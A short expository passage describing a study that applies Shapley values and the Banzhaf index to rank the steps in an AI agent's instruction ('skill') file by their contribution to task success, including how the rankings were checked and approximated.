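Written instructions fall somewhere in between. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies "skills", files of step-by-step guidance that an agent reads before a task. The players are the steps in the file, and the payoff is the agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks. The agent starts afresh with each shortened file, so no later text can preserve a deleted step. When the researchers removed one step at a time from the full skill, many steps received the same score, as we would expect if the instructions overlap, but Shapley values distinguished between them.

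To check the rankings, they removed the top-ranked steps and averaged the success rate over every version of the skill that lacked them. Success dropped clearly when they removed steps in the Shapley order. This test favours methods that average over many coalitions. When only one step has been removed, the average is lowest if that step has the highest Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally and often ranks players much as the Shapley value does. Someone who wants to shorten a skill would learn more by deleting the lowest-ranked steps from the full version and checking whether the agent still succeeds.

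For longer skills, Liu, Zhang and colleagues estimate the shares from a limited number of versions, choosing those for which the steps' effects seem most uncertain. They describe the result as a biased approximation meant for ranking steps. It averages each step's effects separately, so the estimates need not add up to the skill's total effect.
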